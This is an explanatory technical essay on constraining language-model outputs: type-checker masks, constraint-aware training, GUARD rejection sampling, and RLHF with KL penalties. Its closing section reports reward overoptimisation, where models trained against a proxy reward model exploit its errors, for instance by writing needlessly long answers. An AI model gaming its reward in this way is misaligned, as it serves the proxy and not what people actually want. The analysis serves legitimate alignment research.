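Mündler and colleagues use an automaton, as the JSON engines do, but its states also record the declared variables, their types and the type that the current expression must end up with. To decide what may follow `num`, the checker searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. The edge `.toString` leads from "number" to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text", the required type, so the checker allows `.toString`. It rejects any continuation from which the search finds no path to the required type.

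Running this search for every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so the decoder checks only the tokens it draws, as in the method of Lipkin and colleagues. It usually needs only a few attempts.

### Compile errors and working programs

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on TypeScript versions of two standard sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Type constraints cut compile errors by more than half. The number of working programs rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, when the models wrote new code or translated it from another language. At that rate, a model that had solved half of the tasks would solve about 52% or 53%. When the models repaired code that did not compile, the number of working repairs rose by 37%.

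A retest in June 2026 found no such gain. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same checker on the same six models, ten times per setting, with a limit of 1,000 tokens or five minutes per task. On HumanEval, at a setting that makes the model nearly always choose its most probable token, the results (in per cent) were:

| Model | Compiles, no mask | Compiles, mask | Works, no mask | Works, mask |
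|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8 | 90.7 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.6 | 92.7 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98.3 | 94.6 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1 | 90.9 | 82.3 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 98.3 | 95.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6 | 94.9 | 50.3 | 46.5 |

The mask lowered the share of working programs for every model. When sampling was more random, it raised the compile rate for some models. For example, CodeLlama's rose from 85.5% to 92.0%, but its share of working programs did not improve.

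A sound mask should never produce a finished program that fails to compile. Many of the failures were unfinished programs that had hit the limit, and the checker crashed on some tasks. For Qwen2.5 32B, though, the limit stopped only 3.5% of the masked programs, so it explains at most a third of the ten-point drop in working code. One cause of the rest is the checker's treatment of valid programs.

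### Why checkers reject valid programs

Programmers often call a function before defining it. A checker that accepts the unknown name may be unsound, because the program may never define it. A checker that rejects the name is incomplete. The checker could also accept the name and go back if the definition never arrives, but as Biagiola and colleagues point out, doing this often enough amounts to rejection sampling.

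The TypeScript checker rejects such names. It also doesn't support imports, programmer-defined types or type inference, in which the compiler works out a type the programmer didn't state. Biagiola and colleagues tested the checker on 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without a mask and that the real compiler had accepted. It rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

In one of their examples, the mask removes a valid choice. While writing a program to count palindromes, the model starts to call `isPalindrome`, a function it would define later in the program. The checker rejects this name after the model has already written `is`, so the model completes it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for invalid numbers. The program compiles but gives wrong answers. On other tasks, the same substitution made the model loop until it reached the limit.

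A better sampler could correct the distortion in the bit-string examples, but here the rule itself excludes valid programs. If the model would have written one of those programs without the rule, even exact sampling from the constrained distribution would never produce it.

Cesario, one of the researchers behind the retest, presented the same finding at PLDI, a programming languages conference, in June 2026. *Language Models Need Some Space* (Cesario, 2026) argues that a checker should never let an invalid program through, but that overly restrictive rules make models worse at following instructions and writing working code.

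To measure the effect of incompleteness separately, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files with a grammar small enough to enforce completely. They gave models 100 tasks and then removed harmless features from the grammar, one at a time. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference answer, in per cent:

| Mask | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
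|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model greatly but didn't help the largest, which hardly ever made syntax errors. Banning comments made no difference. Banning the space before an equals sign, which doesn't affect a file's meaning, cut the largest model's score by 97%. Nearly all of its outputs hit the limit of 60 seconds or 512 tokens, so the drop mostly reflects unfinished outputs. The model probably assigns that space such a high probability that no good alternative remains when the mask removes it.

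For a developer, the share of valid outputs a checker rejects therefore matters less than how often the model would generate those outputs. A simple test is to run the checker on compilable code that the model wrote without a mask, as the researchers did with Gemma.

### Changing the language to suit the checker

A developer who controls the programming language can avoid much of this trade-off. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) deals with video games that generate new rules during play, when no programmer can fix a faulty script. It introduces sLua, a simplified version of the scripting language Lua in which every variable has a declared type. Because the type comes before the value, the checker can usually determine what kind of expression must follow.

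Their checker is a tree of small parsers, each of which handles one construct, such as a text expression or a function call. Each new parser receives the variables and functions available at that point in the code. If the code could continue in several ways, the tree has a branch for each, and the checker drops a branch when the model's next tokens contradict it. Li and colleagues claim that this method is sound and complete for sLua, meaning that it excludes every script with a scope or type error and allows every correct one.

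They also extend the guarantee from compiling to running. Restricting the language and carefully designing the functions that scripts can call ensures that every script finishes without an error. The TypeScript checker does not guarantee this, since well-typed code can still crash or run forever. A script that is "correct" in this sense may still not do what the prompt asked. For example, a game script could run without errors but make the game unplayable. The approach also depends on a free choice of language, so it does not work for someone who needs TypeScript.

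### Training the model towards the checker

When the language is fixed, the remaining option is to change the model. Biagiola and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. A program scored 1 if the type checker accepted it and 0 if not, so training gave the model a soft incentive to follow the same rule that the hard mask enforced at decoding time.

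Fine-tuning raised the share of unmasked HumanEval programs that the checker accepted from 72% to 92%. For Qwen2.5 32B, the share of working programs rose from 72.3% to 77.6% with the mask and stayed at about 82% without it. The gap between masked and unmasked scores also narrowed for Gemma 2 2B, but only because its unmasked score fell from 35.7% to 32.8% while its masked score stayed at 32%. The reward depended only on whether the types were acceptable, so a program that compiled and did nothing useful scored as well as one that worked.

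Masking therefore still did no better than using the model without it. The test also favors the method, since the training and test tasks came from the same benchmarks.

### Leaving the checker's work out of training

In ordinary training, a model learns both which tokens are invalid and which valid token is the right one. Learning to avoid the invalid tokens may be wasted effort if a mask will always remove them. Kim (2026) proposes omitting that part of training in *Constraint-Aware Training*, published in October.

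The usual training loss for one token is −log p(y), where y is the correct next token and p is the model's probability for it. If S is the set of admissible tokens, the loss splits into two parts:

−log p(y) = −log p(S) − log( p(y) / p(S) )

Here p(S) is the feasible mass. The first part of the loss falls as the model moves probability away from inadmissible tokens. The second part, which is the only part that constraint-aware training keeps, measures how well the model chooses among the admissible tokens after masking.

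Suppose the candidates are x, y and z, the right answer is x, and z is inadmissible because the program never declared it. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has an ordinary loss of 1.20, of which 0.51 comes from the probability on z and 0.69 from the even split between x and y. If training moves most of z's probability equally to x and y, giving 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the ordinary loss falls to 0.80. The constraint-aware loss stays at 0.69, because x and y are still equally likely once z is masked.

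Kim also considers giving the first part its own weight. Ordinary training corresponds to a weight of 1 and constraint-aware training to 0, so the first part is in effect a soft penalty on inadmissible tokens. He leaves other weights to future work.

Masking distorts a model because training fitted the unmasked probabilities. Constraint-aware training fits the masked probabilities directly, and Kim shows that this brings the masked model's distribution over whole outputs as close as possible to the training data. The constrained target is then no longer a relevant standard, because nobody intends to use the unmasked model.

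### How much a model can save

Kim proves that leaving out this lesson can allow a smaller model. A language model's last layer converts a list of numbers into a score for every token, and the length of that list is the model's width. Suppose there are five variable names, and any two may be in scope (available at that point in the program). With a mask, a width of one is enough. The last layer can multiply the single number by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to score the five names, and for any two names, some value of that number gives the right odds between them.

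This fails without a mask because changing the number can only keep or reverse the order of the names, so the model can never rank the second and fourth names above the other three. It needs a width of at least four. In general, if the admissible tokens can be any m from a pool of at least 2m + 1, the minimum width is m − 1 with constraint-aware training and 2m with ordinary training.

Kim tested this on an artificial language with 61 variable names, 12 of them in scope at a time. In theory, the constraint-aware model needs a width of at least 11 and the ordinary model at least 24. The constraint-aware model's avoidable error, measured in nats, fell from 0.01 at width 10 to 0.0004 at width 11. The ordinary model's error was above 0.8 at every width below 24 and still 0.05 at width 64. Adding a mask to the ordinary model at test time reduced its error, but never to the level of the constraint-aware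 model.

A second experiment made the constraint harder to check. The admissible names depended on the value of an arithmetic formula, so the ordinary model had to learn to evaluate it. Its error fell from 1.1 nats with two layers to 0.53 with eight, while the constraint-aware model's error was about 0.00003 at every depth. A third experiment varied the amount of training data. Constraint-aware models had an average error of about 0.0004 with 2.4 million examples, while ordinary models with a mask had about 0.007 even after 36 million.

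These gaps are very large, partly because the artificial languages separate the two lessons completely. In the first experiment, a function name in the prompt determines which variables are preferred, and scope determines only which are available. In real code, knowing a variable's type or where it was declared probably also helps a model choose the right one. A model that never learned scope might therefore choose worse among the valid names, and these experiments could not detect that. The width result is unlikely to matter much for large models, whose widths are in the thousands.

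The method also requires the checker to admit every token in the training data, because masking a correct token sets its probability to zero and makes the loss infinite. The TypeScript checker, which rejected 23% of Gemma's valid programs, would probably fail this requirement on much real code. The mask must also always be on. Unlike the model in OpenAI's JSON system, a constraint-aware model is not trained to avoid inadmissible tokens, so its training offers no protection if the checker misses one.

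### Reinforcement learning with the mask on

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, keep the mask on while the model practises, which ensures that every output in training is valid. The reward can then concentrate on whether an output is any good, and the method needs no correct answers to learn from. For each input:

1. The model writes three random outputs under the mask, and a beam search adds a fourth.
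2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output, without a mask. One score is how probable the output is given the input. The other is how probable the input is given the output.
3. Training makes an output more likely if its combined score beats the average of the other three, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Scoring without a mask matters because rescaling can make an output look probable even when the model finds it very unlikely. The second score discourages vague outputs that would suit almost any input. Using either score alone could do harm. On one task, training the largest model only to make the input recoverable lowered its performance from 75.2 to 59.7.

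Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on three tasks: turning English into glosses (written labels for signs), sorting scientific abstracts into fields, and finding names in news text. Each task has its own accuracy measure, out of 100. All of the results below use a mask:

| Task and model | Greedy | Beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
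| Glosses, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

The average gain over greedy decoding was 9.8 points across the nine combinations of task and model. Beam search was still better at finding names, but it has to follow three candidates for every output, while GrammarRL needs extra computation only during training. The results come from one training run per configuration, so they don't show how much the gains would vary across runs.

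Kim's constraint-aware training ignores the feasible mass, whereas GrammarRL rewards valid outputs to which the unmasked model already assigns high probability, which should make the mask intervene less. Tuccio and colleagues did not include program code among the GrammarRL tasks and leave it to future work. The model must also be retrained for each new grammar.

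## A required word: what fine-tuning alone cannot guarantee

Most of the rules so far forbid something, such as an unclosed bracket or an undeclared name, but a rule can also require something, such as a particular word in the text. A mask can do little to enforce this requirement, because almost every token is admissible until there is barely room left for the word. Fine-tuning can make the word much more likely to appear but can't guarantee it.

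### Prompts, soft decoding and hard decoding

Mousavi and Termehchy (2023) compared several ways of requiring words without changing the model in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*. They tested the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on CommonGen, a benchmark that supplies three to five words, such as "dog", "run" and "field", and asks for a sentence containing all of them in some form. The soft method was NeuroLogic, a beam search with a penalty for missing words. The hard method was Sequential Monte Carlo with a mask, which they programmed to fill the required words into the sentence.

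| Method | Sentences with every word (%) | Overlap with human-written sentences (out of 100) | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 38.7 | 31.3 | 1.8 |
| Soft decoding alone | 0.0 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Hard decoding alone | 100 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Prompt and soft decoding | 75.5 | 39.4 | 5.1 |
| Prompt and hard decoding | 100 | 28.6 | 30.0 |

The prompts in the table include two worked examples. Without them, soft decoding reached 83.4%, the best result of any method without a guarantee.

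Soft decoding alone probably failed because nothing prompted Llama 2 to write about dogs and fields, and a penalty can only affect the choice among the model's candidate words. NeuroLogic's developers had tested it on a fine-tuned model, but Mousavi and Termehchy didn't fine-tune any model, so their comparison doesn't show how much fine-tuning would have helped. Hard decoding included every required word, but its sentences were less like human ones, and using more particles didn't improve them.

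### Forcing the word in at the end

Kim and colleagues, whose 2024 paper defined the constrained target, measured this loss on a simpler task. Gemma-2B, an open Google model with two billion parameters, generates 30 tokens with no prompt, and the text must contain the word "amazing". Only 0.23% of its texts do.

A sampler can guarantee the word by letting the model write freely and forcing "amazing" as the last token if it has not yet appeared. A mask with a 30-token budget would do much the same, since the word still fits after any earlier token. The KL divergence of the constrained target g from the forcing sampler was 6.06 nats. From the original model, which ignores the rule, it is −log 0.0023, or 6.07 nats.

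Forcing the word therefore brings the model hardly any closer to the target. More than 99% of the sampler's outputs are texts about something else with "amazing" added at the end. Texts that use the word naturally before the end keep the same tiny probability as before.

### Why fine-tuning never reaches zero

The alternative is to train the model to use the word. If z(v) is the model's score for token v, the softmax gives that token the probability

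p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning changes the scores, but the exponential of any finite score is positive. The probability of a whole text is a product of these positive numbers, so it is positive too. As Kim and colleagues point out, any text the original model could write is still possible after fine-tuning, including every text that breaks the rule. This applies equally to PPO and DPO, two standard methods of training models on human preferences.

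Fine-tuning should work better for required words than for banned ones. A developer can sample many texts from the model, keep those that satisfy the rule, and train on them. When the rule requires "good", every training text contains an example of the word. Texts that satisfy a ban on "bad" only lack the word, so the model may need a huge number of them to learn to avoid it.

A positive probability may still be too small to matter. A token whose score is 30 below the highest has a probability of less than one in ten trillion. If the gap exceeds about 104, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the exponential to exactly zero. The argument therefore shows that violations are possible in principle, but not how often they happen.

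After training on 800,000 sampled texts with the best method that Kim and colleagues found, the model still left out the required word, "amazing," 58% of the time. But the training also aimed to keep the texts varied. A model that only had to include the word could do so far more reliably by writing the same sentence every time.

A low average rate of violations also offers little protection against users who look for prompts that cause them. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-support bot that hostile users may be able to draw off its intended subject, and proposes a formal guarantee about how a model behaves outside that subject.

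Many systems give some tokens a probability of exactly zero because they don't sample from the full softmax. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.99. Both set all other probabilities to zero, but they select tokens by probability, regardless of the rule. A forbidden token remains available wherever the model gives it a high probability, and a required word may be cut because it is unlikely at most points in a text. These methods would guarantee compliance only if fine-tuning had pushed every forbidden token below the cutoff in all possible contexts, and nobody can test them all. Kim and colleagues used neither method because both distort the model's distribution.

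### A rule no efficient model can match

Even a model that could produce exact zeros might be unable to match the constrained target. Kim and colleagues prove this for some rules in their Theorem 1, which assumes that P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

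Under this assumption, there is a language model a and a rule b, both computable in polynomial time, for which no polynomial-time model that writes one token at a time has the same distribution as the constrained target g.

The proof uses logical formulas such as

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

Setting x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false satisfies this formula. Changing x₁ to false makes the first bracket fail. Checking one setting is quick, but no known method can quickly decide whether a long formula has any setting that works. The argument has four steps:

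1. The original model writes a formula followed by a setting of its variables. It gives every combination a positive probability, whether or not the setting is correct.
2. The rule accepts a text only if the setting satisfies the formula, which a program can check quickly.
3. Under the constrained target, a text can therefore begin with a given formula only if some setting satisfies it. Any other formula has probability zero as an opening.
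4. Suppose an efficient model matched this target. A program could run the model over any formula, multiply the next-token probabilities and see whether the product was zero. This would quickly decide whether the formula had a solution, contradicting the assumption that P differs from NP.

A sound and complete mask would have the same problem, since it would have to determine whether a formula had a solution before the model could finish writing it. An ordinary softmax model can't match the target anyway, because it can't give an unsolvable formula a probability of zero. The theorem matters more for models that can, such as masked ones.

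The theorem shows only that some such rule exists, not that requiring "amazing" is one. Kim and colleagues say they know of no way to match the target in that case and doubt that one exists. Matching the target is easy for some rules. If a text must begin with a certain phrase, the model can start from that phrase and continue as usual.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a close approximation. However, *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which inspired the theorem, proves that for some distributions even approximating the next-token probabilities is hard. More data or longer training doesn't help unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. This result needs a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and it too concerns distributions built for the proof.

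The difficulty can also come from the model instead of the rule. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) uses a rule that only fixes the length of the text. Its artificial model writes random bits, which serve as true/false values for the variables in a logical formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the text ends immediately. Otherwise, the model adds one more symbol. The share of texts with the shorter length therefore equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, and computing it exactly means counting those assignments.

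Pachet and Roy say their results are consistent with a familiar failing of language models, which often write a line of verse that is one syllable too long or doesn't quite rhyme. The connection is loose, since a real language model does not end its sentences according to a hidden logical formula. Worst-case proofs explain why no general method exists, but we need experiments to show how close training can get in ordinary cases.

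### Training a proposal and discarding its failures

The method that Kim and colleagues propose, GUARD, trains a proposal model a′ to approximate the constrained target, then applies rejection sampling to the proposal instead of the original model. Every text that GUARD returns therefore satisfies the rule. What remains to measure is how many texts it discards and how far its outputs are from the target. One equation covers both:

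KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) − log AR

- g is the constrained target.
- a′ is the proposal model.
- g′ is the distribution of the texts that GUARD returns, which is a′ restricted to valid texts and rescaled.
- AR is the acceptance rate of a′.

For a valid text y, the rescaling gives a′(y) = AR · g′(y), so log(g(y)/a′(y)) equals log(g(y)/g′(y)) − log AR. Averaging over texts from g gives the equation.

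Neither term on the right can be negative, so lowering KL(g ‖ a′) puts a tighter limit on both the distortion and the number of discarded texts. If the original model serves as the proposal, there is no distortion, and the low acceptance rate accounts for all 6.07 nats. Training introduced some distortion, with KL(g ‖ g′) at 0.633 nats, but raised the acceptance rate to 0.416, which adds only 0.88 nats, so the total fell to about 1.5 nats.

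KL(g ‖ a′) is large when the proposal rarely generates texts that are common under the target. This direction of the divergence matters because rejection sampling can remove invalid texts but can't add valid ones that the proposal never generates. The proposal therefore needs to cover the whole target, even if it also produces many invalid texts.

The simplest way to train the proposal is to fine-tune it on valid texts from the original model, but at an acceptance rate of 0.23%, 800,000 texts yield only about 1,800 examples. Kim and colleagues got better results with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which draws texts from the proposal as it learns. Invalid texts have no effect on the update. DPG weights each valid text by g(y)/a′(y), so texts that the proposal still produces too rarely have the most influence. As the proposal improves, more of its texts are valid and it learns faster.

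DPG starts slowly because almost no early texts contain the required word, "amazing". To speed it up, the researchers first drew 10,000 texts from the original model using a prompt that asked for the word, then fine-tuned the proposal on the texts that contained it. They call this a warm start.

### "Amazing" texts and happy endings

Their second experiment used a version of GPT-2 already fine-tuned on short everyday stories. Each prompt was two unhappy sentences, for example about a mother angry with her daughter for coming home late. The model had to continue the story and end on a happy sentence. A text counted as valid if an emotion classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for joy.

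| | Contains "amazing" | Happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2B | GPT-2 |
| Acceptance rate, original model | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| Acceptance rate, trained proposal | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Average attempts per valid text, original model | 435 | 200 |
| Average attempts per valid text, trained proposal | 2.4 | 3.3 |

When the required word is "amazing", GUARD saves about 433 attempts per valid text. These savings offset the 800,000 texts drawn for training after about 1,850 outputs, or somewhat later once the training updates are included. For a handful of texts, discarding failures from the original model takes less computation and is exact. GUARD suits a rule that a service applies thousands of times, because each new word needs another round of training.

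Rejection sampling has no fixed limit on the number of attempts. A service that stopped after 20 attempts with the trained proposal would fail to return a text for about one in 47,000 requests, but it would still never return a text without the word.

### Prompting reduces variety

Prompting raises the acceptance rate without any training, but it changes the texts. Kim and colleagues compared valid texts from the constrained target, GUARD and the prompted model by measuring how much the texts in each group overlapped in five-word sequences and how similar they were in meaning. Lower figures mean more variety.

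| Source of valid texts | "Amazing", word overlap | "Amazing", similar meaning | Stories, word overlap | Stories, similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained target | 0.032 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| GUARD | 0.040 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Prompted model | 0.156 | 0.488 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

GUARD's texts were nearly as varied as the target's, while the prompted texts repeated each other much more. The prompted texts also tended to use "amazing" near the beginning, whereas the target and GUARD spread it fairly evenly through the text. "Restaurant" and "world" also tended to appear early in the prompted texts. The prompted model's stories turned cheerful abruptly and early instead of building up to a happy ending.

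Quasi-rejection sampling can also reduce GUARD's remaining distortion by discarding, along with invalid texts, some valid ones that the proposal produces more often than the target does. In a test with a less accurate proposal, it halved the measured divergence with 1.36 times the computation, but cutting the divergence by 90% took almost ten times as much. The test compared only where "amazing" appeared in the text, so it probably understates the remaining divergence.

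The guarantee still covers only what the filter measures. One accepted story begins with an uncle who is ill and can't afford health care, and ends with "He had a wonderful 18 month treatment and I feel much better today." The classifier checks the last sentence for joy, so it doesn't detect that the patient has changed from the uncle to the narrator.

Kim and colleagues suggest that GUARD could also enforce safety rules in chat models. The filter would probably have to be a classifier there too, because no exact test for harm exists. Rejection sampling would then return only texts the classifier accepted, which could include harmful ones it missed.

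### Making the guarantee cheaper without losing variety

Later work also trains a model and leaves the guarantee to a checker. Kim (not the Kim behind GUARD) does this with a mask in the constraint-aware training described earlier. Researchers from the GUARD group have instead studied what a model should learn if a checker will discard its failures.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically. They trained it towards the constrained target, with correctness as the rule. They also introduced a setting, α, that controls which mistakes training penalises most. When α is near 0, training mainly penalises the model for missing correct proofs that the original model could find, as GUARD does, and when α is near 1, it mainly penalises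 incorrect proofs.

With high values of α, single attempts were about as accurate as with ordinary reinforcement learning. At α = 0.25, they were less accurate, but the model had the best chance of finding at least one correct proof in 256 attempts. A model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, did much better than the original model when each had few attempts, but the original did better once each had 16. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

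Someone who can check proofs and discard the wrong ones may therefore find the more varied model more useful, even though it fails more often. The evidence comes from one model and 200 test problems. Kruszewski and colleagues also caution that weaker adherence could be a concern when a model is meant to follow a policy. They suggest GUARD as a possible remedy, but it requires running a checker every time the model generates a text.

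Learning from a model's own outputs is harder when the required item almost never appears in them. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) generates action plans under hard constraints, using a simpler model to estimate which steps can still lead to a valid plan. Some tasks required the actions SLEEP or PLUGIN, neither of which appeared in about 100 million tokens of the language model's unconstrained output. A simpler model trained on that output gave these actions almost no probability, so it steered plans away from the steps the rules required. A version that treated all continuations as equally likely avoided this problem. Overall, the two versions scored within a few points of each other, and the trained one did better where its data covered the valid continuations.

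GUARD's warm start handles the same difficulty by prompting the model for the first valid examples. This works for "amazing", which Gemma-2B readily produces when prompted. If even a prompted model never produces a valid text, DPG has no examples to learn from.

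## Reward training with a KL penalty: a soft limit under optimisation

A program can check whether a reply contains a closing bracket or the word "amazing", but not whether it is funny. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses humour as an example of a goal that developers can't write down as a training target, but people can say which of two replies is funnier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such judgements into a score and trains the model to raise it. The score is only an estimate of what people want, so developers usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

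### From comparisons to a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. The result usually serves as the reference model.
2. The reference model writes pairs of responses, and people pick the better one in each pair.
3. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every response a number, its reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

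The third step assumes that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, equal rewards mean that people split evenly between two responses, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the higher-reward response, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the method assumes that a single score can express what people want and that a network can learn it. With limited feedback, the network can give badly wrong scores to responses unlike the ones people compared.

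### The penalised objective and its solution

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective. With π for the model in training, a for the reference model and the prompt left out, it is:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ a)

The expectation is over responses y sampled from π. In practice, training applies the penalty at each token and usually adds the reward at the end of the response. If π gives a sampled token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the penalty for that token is β · log 2, or about 0.69β.

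The best possible π multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales:

π\*(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π\*. One of the chat-safety methods described later applies the same exponential form at each token.

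The formula shows why the limit is soft. Suppose the reward subtracts 10 from every forbidden output and treats all outputs equally otherwise. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a forbidden output by exp(−10), or about 0.000045. If 10% of the reference model's outputs were forbidden, about one in 200,000 would still be forbidden after training. Only an infinite penalty would reduce that fraction to zero, and π\* would then be the constrained target g.

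Other parts of the reward can offset the penalty. A forbidden answer that earns 8 points for helpfulness is only 2 points worse overall than a permitted answer that earns none, so its odds fall to 14% of their original value.

The KL penalty does not distinguish forbidden outputs from permitted ones. It pulls the model back towards all of the reference model's behaviour, including its faults. With β = 5 instead of 1, the same 10-point deduction reduces the share of forbidden outputs only from 10% to 1.5%. With β = 0.5, it multiplies their odds by about two billionths, but the model is also freer to exploit mistakes in the reward. Developers who care about one kind of harm can give it a separate limit, as the next section describes.

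These figures describe the ideal solution, which real training may not reach. They also apply only if the reward model detects every forbidden output, because any it misses get no deduction.

### The case for the penalty

Reward training does not need a written rule. People can judge whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is rude without defining clarity or rudeness, and the reward model can learn from their choices. A mask cannot enforce these qualities, because no checker can determine which next tokens can still lead to a polite ending.

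The KL penalty partly protects against errors in the reward. The reward model learned from the reference model's responses, so it should be most accurate on similar responses. Keeping the policy (the model being trained) close to the reference model also limits how much reward the policy can gain from errors.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit of this kind. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the reference model can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). The proof starts from a general inequality, which for any positive t gives

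average gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives the limit.

They apply it to the true reward, but the same reasoning covers any normally distributed quantity, including the reward model's errors. If those errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point, a policy within 2 nats of the reference model can gain at most 2 points from them, and a policy within 8 nats can gain at most 4. This limit holds for any training algorithm, but it assumes the errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare.

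### Overoptimisation

When a model is trained too far on an imperfect reward, the reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they replaced people with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses.

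They used these labels to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

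best-of-n: R = d · (A − B · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (A − B · log d)

A and B are constants fitted to each setting. Roughly, A describes the early gain and B the later damage. The formulas imply that the gain from best-of-n sampling falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. It correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

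More data and larger proxies reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything. A larger language model started with a better score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for a similar improvement, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

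One likely cause is that the proxy learns a pattern that holds only for responses like those in its training data. If longer answers in that data are usually better, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

In these experiments, the KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would have done, and left a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings, and they switched the penalty off in all their other experiments.

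These models are now old, and the gold model only imitates human judgement. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results for these methods with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad and colleagues ask how large a KL budget a given amount of data can support. In their model, each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and rewards of different responses are unrelated. M comparisons can therefore provide information about at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant on average. This leads to a combined limit:

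gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Increasing the budget K beyond the logarithm of the number of comparisons can't raise the limit, because the data isn't enough to identify which further responses are good. Doubling the useful budget therefore takes roughly the square of the original number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best achievable gain followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), while √M reached only 0.803. Because log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, the results for that proxy hardly distinguish the two logarithmic curves, although √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and the researchers leave tests with policy training to future work.

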